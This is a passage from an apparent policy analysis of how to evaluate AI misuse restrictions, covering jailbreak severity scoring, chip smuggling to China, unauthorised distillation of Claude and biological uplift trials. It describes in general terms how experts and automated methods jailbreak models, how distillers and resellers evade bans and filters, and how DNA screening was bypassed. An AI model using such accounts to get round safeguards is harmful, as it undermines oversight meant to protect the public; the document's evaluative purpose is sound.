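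A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. Zero successes in 225 attempts is consistent with a true rate of about 1 per cent, and at that rate someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

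Stricter safeguards can also increase the number of reported jailbreaks. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Someone who gets a harmless request past these filters can then report it as a jailbreak. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

### A severity scale with a moving baseline

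After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the rating on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
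| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

A reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and can raise that level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0, however easy or well known it is. According to Riegler and colleagues, the gain is zero when a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with similar supporting software and no extra expert help.

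Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw today would receive a 0 because every security scanner detects it. The same jailbreak would have received a higher rating in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then.

If Anthropic's retests are right, the technique in the Amazon report would also receive a 0. The scale would have given both sides a specific question to settle in June, whether public tools could do the same thing, but it would not have determined who should answer it. CNAS proposes a similar assessment but wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. That would be more credible than a developer's rating of its own product.

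The moving baseline suits an urgent decision about one jailbreak, but it makes scores hard to compare over time, as it does with marginal-risk tests. Suppose the average rating falls from 2 to 1 in a year. The developer's safeguards may have improved, or free hacking tools may have become so good that jailbreaks add less, which would be bad for victims. An evaluator could separate these effects by rating the new jailbreaks twice, once against current public tools and once against last year's.

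### Whether defenders use the time

Delaying a model's release reduces harm only if someone uses the time to fix software flaws. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank has to repair what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can fix some of the flaws before an attack begins.

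In Gans's model, how well the bank uses early access depends on how much of the damage from a breach it has to pay for. A bank that must pay for more of the damage makes more repairs, but an attacker who expects the repairs will hurry, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. Delaying the AI model's release also keeps its other benefits from everyone else. Depending on the size of these effects, the best policy may be to withhold the AI model, stage its release or release it at once.

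For Project Glasswing, the number of flaws found would measure activity. The share of exposed machines that users patched before attackers gained the same capability would be much closer to a measure of outcomes. Suppose partners find 1,000 equally widespread flaws, software makers publish fixes for 700 of them in time, and users install each fix on 60 per cent of the affected machines. The programme would have removed 42 per cent of the exposure. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a published patch, so the 28 per cent with a published fix that users haven't installed may be in more danger than before.

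Anthropic's posts about the suspension do not give the number of flaws that Glasswing partners fixed or the number of machines that received the fixes. The restricted release plausibly helped defenders, but without these figures there is no way to tell how much.

The June directive also took time away from defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, about a tenth of a 4-to-7-month window, and those outside the first group of approved American organisations waited longer. The loss may have been smaller in practice because the directive left Anthropic's other models available.

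### What restricting one model misses

A model's hacking ability depends partly on the software around it, which divides up the work, runs tools and checks results. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a small program and had a model with only 1.2 billion parameters look for them. The system found all nine with hand-built supporting software. Without those hand-built parts, the model could not trigger any, although it pointed to two of the right lines of code.

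The researchers had refined the software against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it would work on real programs. They also cite a study using much harder tasks, in which the same model's success rate ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the software around it. A regulator that suspends one model therefore removes one component, and attackers may be able to make up some of the loss by improving the others.

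*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues more broadly that concentrating on closed models can divert attention from operators' skill, open-weight models and basic protections such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. Those protections work whichever model an attacker uses, so they remain useful when a rival catches up.

The small-model experiment also supports restriction to some extent, because a novice with a weak model and no supporting software would have found almost nothing. Riegler and colleagues respond that offensive-AI policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who can build or obtain the software. That focus seems too narrow, given the break-ins by the lone hacktivist whom Anthropic banned. Withholding a model could reduce harm from such people, even if it barely slowed an intelligence service. Riegler and colleagues accept that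 restriction is necessary and delays misuse somewhat.

Graylin and Rosenwasser worry more about displacement. They argue that sudden suspensions lead foreign customers to prefer open-weight models, which no government can switch off. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as free of borders. But Z.ai must have trained the model before the directive, so the directive could have affected only the release date and the advertising. Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining users since late 2024, so their current popularity is weak evidence about the effect of the June directive.

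A better test would follow organisations that were using Fable 5 when Anthropic shut it down. An evaluator could check how many moved to open-weight models during the 19-day shutdown and how many were still using them months later, then compare them with similar customers who had used only Anthropic's other models. The effect might be small, because few organisations would have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available.

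## Smuggled AI chips and unauthorised distillation

The June directive kept two American models from everyone for less than three weeks. A much longer US campaign targets Chinese AI developers in particular. Since October 2022 the government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and prosecutors have charged people with smuggling them. American developers also try to stop Chinese laboratories from training models on American models' answers. Both efforts are meant to widen or prolong the gap in capability between the two countries' models.

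An evaluator has to consider smuggled chips and distillation together, because a laboratory that is short of one can use more of the other. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that taking data from an American model lets a Chinese developer save its scarce computing power for other work. Stricter chip controls could therefore lead to more distillation. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too, in which case the controls would also limit it.

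### What smuggling cases count

On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to the L.A. Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say Lui claimed the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on. One order was for 27 servers, for about $7.6 million in total. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 chips if each server held eight.

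The $300 million is the value of goods that prosecutors say went to China, so it measures what the authorities failed to stop. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. A rise in prosecutions in 2026 may therefore reflect heavier smuggling two years earlier, better investigation since, or both.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. He pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment covers $2.5 billion in chips sent to a front company, but that prosecutors explicitly claim only $510 million worth of servers reached China. The case is about five times larger if measured by what the front company received than by what allegedly reached China.

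Inspections are an even weaker measure. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, into smugglers who knew that inspectors were coming. The smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. An inspector could find every serial number on the list without seeing any of the original servers.

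### How many chips got through

Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China that year. CNAS's central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000.

The later estimate drew on press investigations and online adverts. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who disclosed their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same shipment. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024.

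Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, published a newer estimate in April 2026. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. It puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, which in simplified form are:

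total smuggled = chips from known cases that reached China ÷ detection rate

total smuggled = sellers in China × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

The known cases come from indictments and journalism, and total about 282,000 H100-equivalents before any allowance for false claims or chips that never arrived. Epoch AI's estimate of the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that appear in known cases, is mostly a guess. It assumes a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the chips in the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 10 per cent implies 1.3 million smuggled chips in all, and 80 per cent implies about 160,000.

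The calculation based on known cases gives a median of 530,000, and the one based on sellers gives 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because court cases and Chinese adverts are different kinds of evidence. But the seller calculation uses CNAS's assumptions about the number of sellers and their sales. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure and estimated 452,000, so the three published totals are not independent.

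Trade statistics provide a separate check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the known cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy very roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Customs figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as shipment through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, importers have little reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs, since selling them is legal in China. An evaluator could update this comparison as new trade figures appear, without waiting for an indictment.

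Nobody can calculate the share of chips intercepted (r in the drug equation S = r × F) from these sources, because Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed and the prosecutions mostly concern chips that got through. The table uses a hypothetical total of 10,000 H100-equivalents seized by the end of 2025 to show what a seizure total would reveal.

| Total that reached China | Alleged in known cases (282,000) as a share of that total | Share intercepted if agencies seized 10,000 |
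|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 97% | 3.3% |
| 660,000 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 1.6 million | 18% | 0.6% |

The same seizures could be more than 3 per cent of the flow or well under 1 per cent. The middle column shows how much investigators may have learned about the trade, often after the chips had arrived. Epoch AI observes that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier shipments.

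Counting chips without adjusting for their computing power can also mislead, as weighing cocaine without testing its purity can. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers switched to newer models. An agency that seized the same number of chips each year could have stopped a much smaller share of the computing power in 2025.

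A measure of Chinese developers' access to computing power has to cover every source, even if the estimate of smuggling is perfect. China had also obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by importing chips legally or making its own. If enforcement had halved smuggling and nothing had replaced the lost chips, China's total would have been about 18 per cent lower on the median estimate (10 to 29 per cent across the range). These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. A developer that lost a smuggled shipment could rent chips instead.

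### The price premium on smuggled chips

The premium Chinese buyers pay over the maker's price would show how much the controls cost them, as the retail price does for drugs. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. Individual deals vary more. One broker sold chips worth $180 million at the maker's price for $230 million, a premium of 28 per cent, while another sold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million.

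These premiums suggest that the controls do make buyers pay more for the same computing power. If all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents carried a premium of 50 to 100 per cent, Chinese buyers paid very roughly $5 billion to $17 billion extra, based on maker's prices of $15,000 to $25,000 each in the known cases. But the chips were not hard to find. "There's no shortage," one distributor said in the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, published in July 2025.

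The premium can also change for reasons unrelated to enforcement. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, and demand for smuggled chips then appeared to fall, which could have lowered the premium even if smuggling had become no easier. Sales figures would help distinguish the effects of enforcement from those of demand. When enforcement tightens, prices should rise and sales should fall, whereas stronger demand raises both.

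A monthly price for the same chip, sold with the same warranty, would therefore be much more informative than the prices now available from scattered deals. A forthcoming US rule could provide a good test. The Commerce Department has said it will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with some exceptions, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. If the rule closes important routes, the premium should rise soon after the rule takes effect, and the mismatch in trade figures should shrink for those five countries without growing for others.

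### Exchanges, accounts and bans

The best-known figures on unauthorised distillation come from Anthropic's February 2026 post. Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The CNAS paper takes all three figures from this post, so it does not independently confirm them. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns against their own models, which supports the broader claim that such campaigns occur.

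According to Anthropic's post, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. The network of 20,000 accounts was a commercial proxy service that resold access to blocked models and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Ordinary users may have been behind most of its accounts.

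CNAS converts the volume into tokens to argue that it matters. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and argues that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. But the three companies did not take equal shares. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the 6.4 billion, so the comparison is much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

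Anthropic gave far larger numbers in its September 2026 threat report. Most of the campaigns targeted the step-by-step reasoning the model produces before it answers, which is especially useful for training other models.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
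| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about twelve times the February figure, but distillation may not have grown twelvefold. Anthropic had improved its detection, the two figures cover different periods, and Anthropic did not state in its February post how long the campaigns lasted. The exchanges also served different purposes. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, while Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Exchanges may also differ in value, since a developer might gain more from one long reasoning record than from a hundred short replies.

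Alibaba's campaign shows why ban totals are weak evidence. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. If the operator replaces every account at once, then:

bans per day = accounts in use ÷ average life of an account in days

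The next table applies this to a campaign of the same size, with an invented price of $5 per account.

| Average life of an account | Bans per day | Exchanges per day | Cost of accounts per 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 350 | 3 million | $0.58 |
| 1 day | 3,500 | 3 million | $5.80 |
| 2 hours | 42,000 | 3 million | $70 |

The number of bans rises by a factor of 120 while the amount of distillation stays the same. Faster bans may still work, because they raise the operator's costs by the same factor. Resellers evidently plan for these costs. One reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, according to CNAS. An evaluator would therefore learn much more from the price of a replacement account and the number of exchanges it makes before a ban than from the number of bans.

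CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim in October 2026 that extraction of Claude's reasoning fell by 90 to 99 per cent after it introduced a new filter. Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. The fall in extraction is a better measure than the bans because it concerns what the distillers obtained. But the figures would not include extraction by a distiller who had learned to avoid the filter. Anthropic says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around its defences.

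Distillers can also switch to other models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards stopped that attempt, but Zhipu still released GLM-5.3, which the US government's testing centre, CAISI, rated the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. It is unknown how much of that ability came from distillation. To measure the overall effect of safeguards, American developers would need to pool their figures on distillation, so that a fall at one company could be compared with a rise at another.

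### What Claude costs in China

Resale prices are harder for Anthropic to influence than its own ban totals, and outsiders can check them. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes proxy services, known as transfer stations, that forward Chinese users' requests to Claude from servers abroad. The stations typically charge 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, and discounts range from 70 to 90 per cent.

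In 2025, Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* had already reported similar prices, with discounts of 70 to 90 per cent and the same rate of 1 yuan to the dollar. Between the two surveys, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership and began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. These measures do not seem to have made access through resellers noticeably more expensive, although the selfie checks were only weeks old when Qian published the second survey.

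Resellers collect free trial credits, split one flat-rate subscription among several users, and sometimes use stolen payment cards, so the low price does not mean they can supply unlimited genuine access at 14 cents. Some developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling records of customers' conversations, which other companies can use to train models. Qian could not verify how common this is, but if it is common, distillers are partly paying for ordinary users' cheap access.

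Quality is another problem, because a reseller can charge for Claude's best model and pass the request to a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 84 per cent for the official service. If half of a customer's requests go to a cheap substitute, a dollar's worth of genuine tokens costs about 28 cents instead of 14, which is still 72 per cent below the official price. If tighter controls led to more substitution, the advertised price could stay at 1 yuan while genuine access became more expensive, so a monthly price series also needs a quality test.

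The price of an official account may be a better guide. In 2025 a monthly Claude Pro account cost about $27 on the shopping site Taobao, 35 per cent above Anthropic's price, while access through a copycat site cost $9. Buyers were evidently willing to pay extra for the real service. If the markup over Anthropic's price rose after the identity checks, that would be fairly good evidence that the checks had made accounts harder to supply.

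Sellers seem to be working harder to get access to Claude. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that some now set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, which is more work than registering with a list of email addresses. But it also describes a rapidly growing market with tens of thousands of resellers, so the extra effort has not yet reduced supply enough to stop the market's growth.

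### Why the effect on capability is hard to isolate

Even if the campaign cut the number of chips and stolen answers that reach Chinese laboratories, an evaluator would still need to know how much worse their models became as a result. CNAS explains that measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the original model nor its private training data, and the distilled answers are scattered across several American companies' records. The training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

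CNAS concludes that outsiders cannot tell from test scores whether Chinese developers copied American models. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Copying could explain this gap, because programming skills may be easier to extract. But a developer with limited money might also concentrate on programming because customers pay for it.

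CNAS nevertheless argues that the companies would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation were not benefiting them. It is reasonable to infer a benefit from their persistence, but we can infer little about its size. A laboratory might distil to save a few million dollars on data that it could have bought elsewhere. Stopping the distillation would then raise the laboratory's costs without delaying its models much.

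Smaller experiments could narrow the range. Researchers could train two copies of a modest open-weight model, giving only one of them answers from a stronger model, and compare the results. CNAS cites limited measurements by Epoch AI that found meaningful gains on particular tests. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected, but its September report does not include the size of those gains. Results from a modest model may not carry over to a very large one that already has good training data.

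ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may also offer a natural comparison. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If Anthropic's new defences matter, laboratories that relied on Claude should lose ground to ByteDance in the following months. The comparison would be imperfect because ByteDance differs from its rivals in more than this policy, and it could benefit indirectly by learning from Chinese open-weight models whose makers did distil.

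### Reading the gap between US and Chinese models

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) puts Chinese models an average of about seven months behind the American frontier since 2023. An average over several years cannot show whether the gap is growing. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months is more recent, and on that measure the gap has narrowed since 2025, but the estimate covers only open-weight models and cyber tasks.

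A gap in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. If the best American score on a test rises by 8 points a year, a rival six months behind trails by 4 points. If progress speeds up to 16 points a year, the same rival trails by 8 points. Evaluators should report the gap in both months and points, and state whether they included models that developers have withheld from the public.

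After four years of restrictions, Chinese laboratories are still only a few months behind, which critics can reasonably see as evidence that the controls are failing. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling supplied about a third of China's computing power. According to Just Security, each restriction produced a workaround. The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market, and Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports China's claim that they have strengthened its domestic industry.

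Defenders of the controls reply that the right comparison is with a world without them, where the gap might be even narrower or China's costs lower. An observed gap of seven months would mean that the campaign gained four months if Chinese models would otherwise have trailed by three, but nothing if they would have trailed by seven anyway.

The claim about costs has the better evidence. Buyers pay large premiums for smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to mass-produce its own chips. It also predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about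 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Some of that gap would exist even without controls because American companies are richer.

The claim that the gap would otherwise be narrower is plausible but much harder to test. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that observers wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls do not work, when much of that progress depends on distillation. This may be true, but if supporters credit the controls for a wide gap and blame distillation for a narrow one, no result could count against the controls. Supporters need to say in advance what they expect to happen if distillation falls.

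If distillation was important, Anthropic's new defences should cause Chinese models trained after the autumn of 2026 to fall further behind in programming and the use of software tools, which the distillation campaigns targeted, than in other skills. A lack of change would be less conclusive, because laboratories can use answers they have already stored or turn to other American providers.

The United States loosened its chip controls in the same year, which makes the effects harder to separate. In January 2026 it began to judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to commercial buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. More chips should help Chinese developers catch up, while less distillation should slow them down. If the gap stays at about seven months through 2027, both changes may have had large effects that cancelled out, or neither may have mattered.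 An evaluator would need figures for H200 deliveries and for distillation across all the American providers to have much chance of telling which.

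## Biological misuse: judging restrictions when the harm is rare

Restrictions on AI help with biological weapons are harder to evaluate than chip controls, whose evaluators can at least watch Chinese models improve from month to month. The biological restrictions are meant to prevent an event that might never have happened anyway. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, past examples of biological misuse of AI have generally come from research settings rather than the real world. Years without an attack are therefore weak evidence that a restriction worked, because an attack might not have happened without the restriction either.

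### What quiet years can show

Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is 1 per cent a year if a restriction is useless and 0.5 per cent if it works. If each year is independent of the others:

chance of no attack in n years = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

The last column of the table shows how confident an evaluator should be that the restriction works if they started at 50 per cent and have seen no attack.

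| Years | Chance of no attack if the restriction is useless | Chance of no attack if it works | Confidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

Five years without an attack are likely whether or not the restriction works, so they provide almost no evidence about its effect. It would take about 460 such years for the evidence to favour the restriction by ten to one. Five years without an attack rule out only very high risks, since even if the risk were 45 per cent a year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attack in that time.

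An attack would not settle the question either. At least one attack in five years is about twice as likely if the restriction is useless (4.9 per cent, against 2.5 per cent if it works), so an attack should lower the evaluator's confidence that the restriction works from 50 per cent to about 34. Investigators would learn much more from how the attacker obtained help and materials than from the fact that an attack occurred.

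An effect too small to see in the record of attacks can still be worth having. If an attack would kill a million people, cutting the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would save an average of 5,000 lives a year. Evaluators therefore need proxies they can measure now, but each of the four main ones leaves out part of the path to harm.

| Substitute | What it measures | What it leaves out |
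|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | Whether AI helps people do laboratory work | Whether they want to cause harm and can get the materials |
| Expert time to defeat safeguards | How hard it is to get a blocked answer | Whether the answer is any use in a laboratory |
| Test orders for synthetic DNA | How often companies fill orders they should refuse | Other sources of material, and the laboratory work |
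| Cases of suspected misuse | What some users attempted | What they intended, and everyone the developer missed |

### Uplift in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

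The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

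That estimate can be turned into a limit on what a restriction could achieve:

largest possible cut in success = 1 − 1 ÷ uplift

An uplift of 1.42 means removing AI completely would cut novices' success by about 30 per cent. The cut would be 62 per cent at the top of the interval, while at the bottom novices would do better without AI.

The lack of a clear difference on the main measure is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance how much uplift would be worrying, then testing whether the results rule it out. Its example is a fivefold uplift, which is well outside this trial's interval. But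 the trial does not rule out a twofold uplift, and in the calculation above, the useless restriction and the working one differed only by a factor of two.

The trial also tested models that are now old. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last part of the trial. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models from 2025 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

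Some of the obstacles participants faced may also have shrunk. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the result is a baseline for mid-2025 and a poor reason to relax a restriction today.

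The trial tested what AI adds but not whether safeguards work, because the researchers used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. To evaluate that restriction, a trial would need a third group using AI with the filters on. The difference in results between the two AI groups would then show how much of the uplift the filters remove.

Such trials take months, and developers release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks. That would save time, but researchers would first need a series of trials to learn how scores relate to uplift. Hong and colleagues found that strong benchmark scores may overstate how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, so a prediction based on scores alone could be badly wrong.

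### Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards

The second substitute is the time experts need to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by having its own experts try to jailbreak leading models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, which is about the same ratio.

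Expert time is a better measure of access than a refusal rate because it captures the effort a determined person has to make. It can also vary widely by subject. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so an average over all subjects would hide the protection that matters most here.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In Davies's data, general capability accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. If a model takes a long time to jailbreak, that is therefore fairly good evidence that the developer's work on safeguards has had an effect. But AISI's experts eventually got past the safeguards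 of every system they tested.

Seven hours of expert work to get past the safeguards is not long for someone planning an attack. Participants in the laboratory trial had 156 hours, in 39 sessions of four hours, and nearly all still failed. The safeguards would add less than 5 per cent to a project of that length for a skilled attacker, though a novice might never get past them. An evaluator of the restriction would most like to know what share of would-be attackers give up, and the number of expert hours doesn't measure that.

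A jailbreak may need to be created only once. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours costs $700. If the expert shares it with 1,000 people before the developer notices, that works out to 70 cents per person. Evaluations should therefore measure how long the developer takes to find and close a working jailbreak, as well as how long experts take to create one.

Automation makes expert time harder to interpret. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software replaces most of the human effort, expert hours can fall towards zero while the computing cost and the number of suspicious requests remain high. Testers would therefore have to record those as well.

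The testers' skill also changes, so they could retest an old model whenever they test a new one. Suppose a model that once took a team 10 minutes to break now takes the same team 2 minutes. The team has become five times as fast, so a new model that takes them 7 hours to break today would have taken them about 35 hours before. Without the retest, the evaluator would greatly underestimate how much harder the new model is to break.

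Attackers can also avoid the best-defended models, and Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Filtering the training data of open-weight models helps somewhat, but AISI reported in October 2026 that fine-tuning may undo this protection in open-weight protein models. Vaccaro and colleagues object that this kind of testing stops once the model produces harmful content, so it does not measure uplift.

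### Test orders for synthetic DNA

Advice from an AI model is no use to an attacker who cannot get the physical materials. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, many of which check their customers and compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Researchers can test these checks by placing orders that a company ought to refuse and measuring the share that companies wrongly fill. Because the testers know every order they placed, they can calculate the detection rate exactly, which AI developers cannot do for their account bans.

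In the best-known test, Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. DC Journal reports that 36 of 38 suppliers (95 per cent) shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry group whose members have committed to screening. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The other company that did not ship may have had a different reason, so testers should record why a supplier did not ship instead of counting every unfilled order as a detection.

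Esvelt, in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, called obtaining the material "surprisingly easy". The orders showed that a barrier many people assumed to exist was mostly missing. They did not show that a novice could have made the virus, and the laboratory trial suggests that most could not. The result is also becoming dated, since UNMC (the University of Nebraska Medical Center) quotes the researchers as saying that it reflects screening practice in October 2023.

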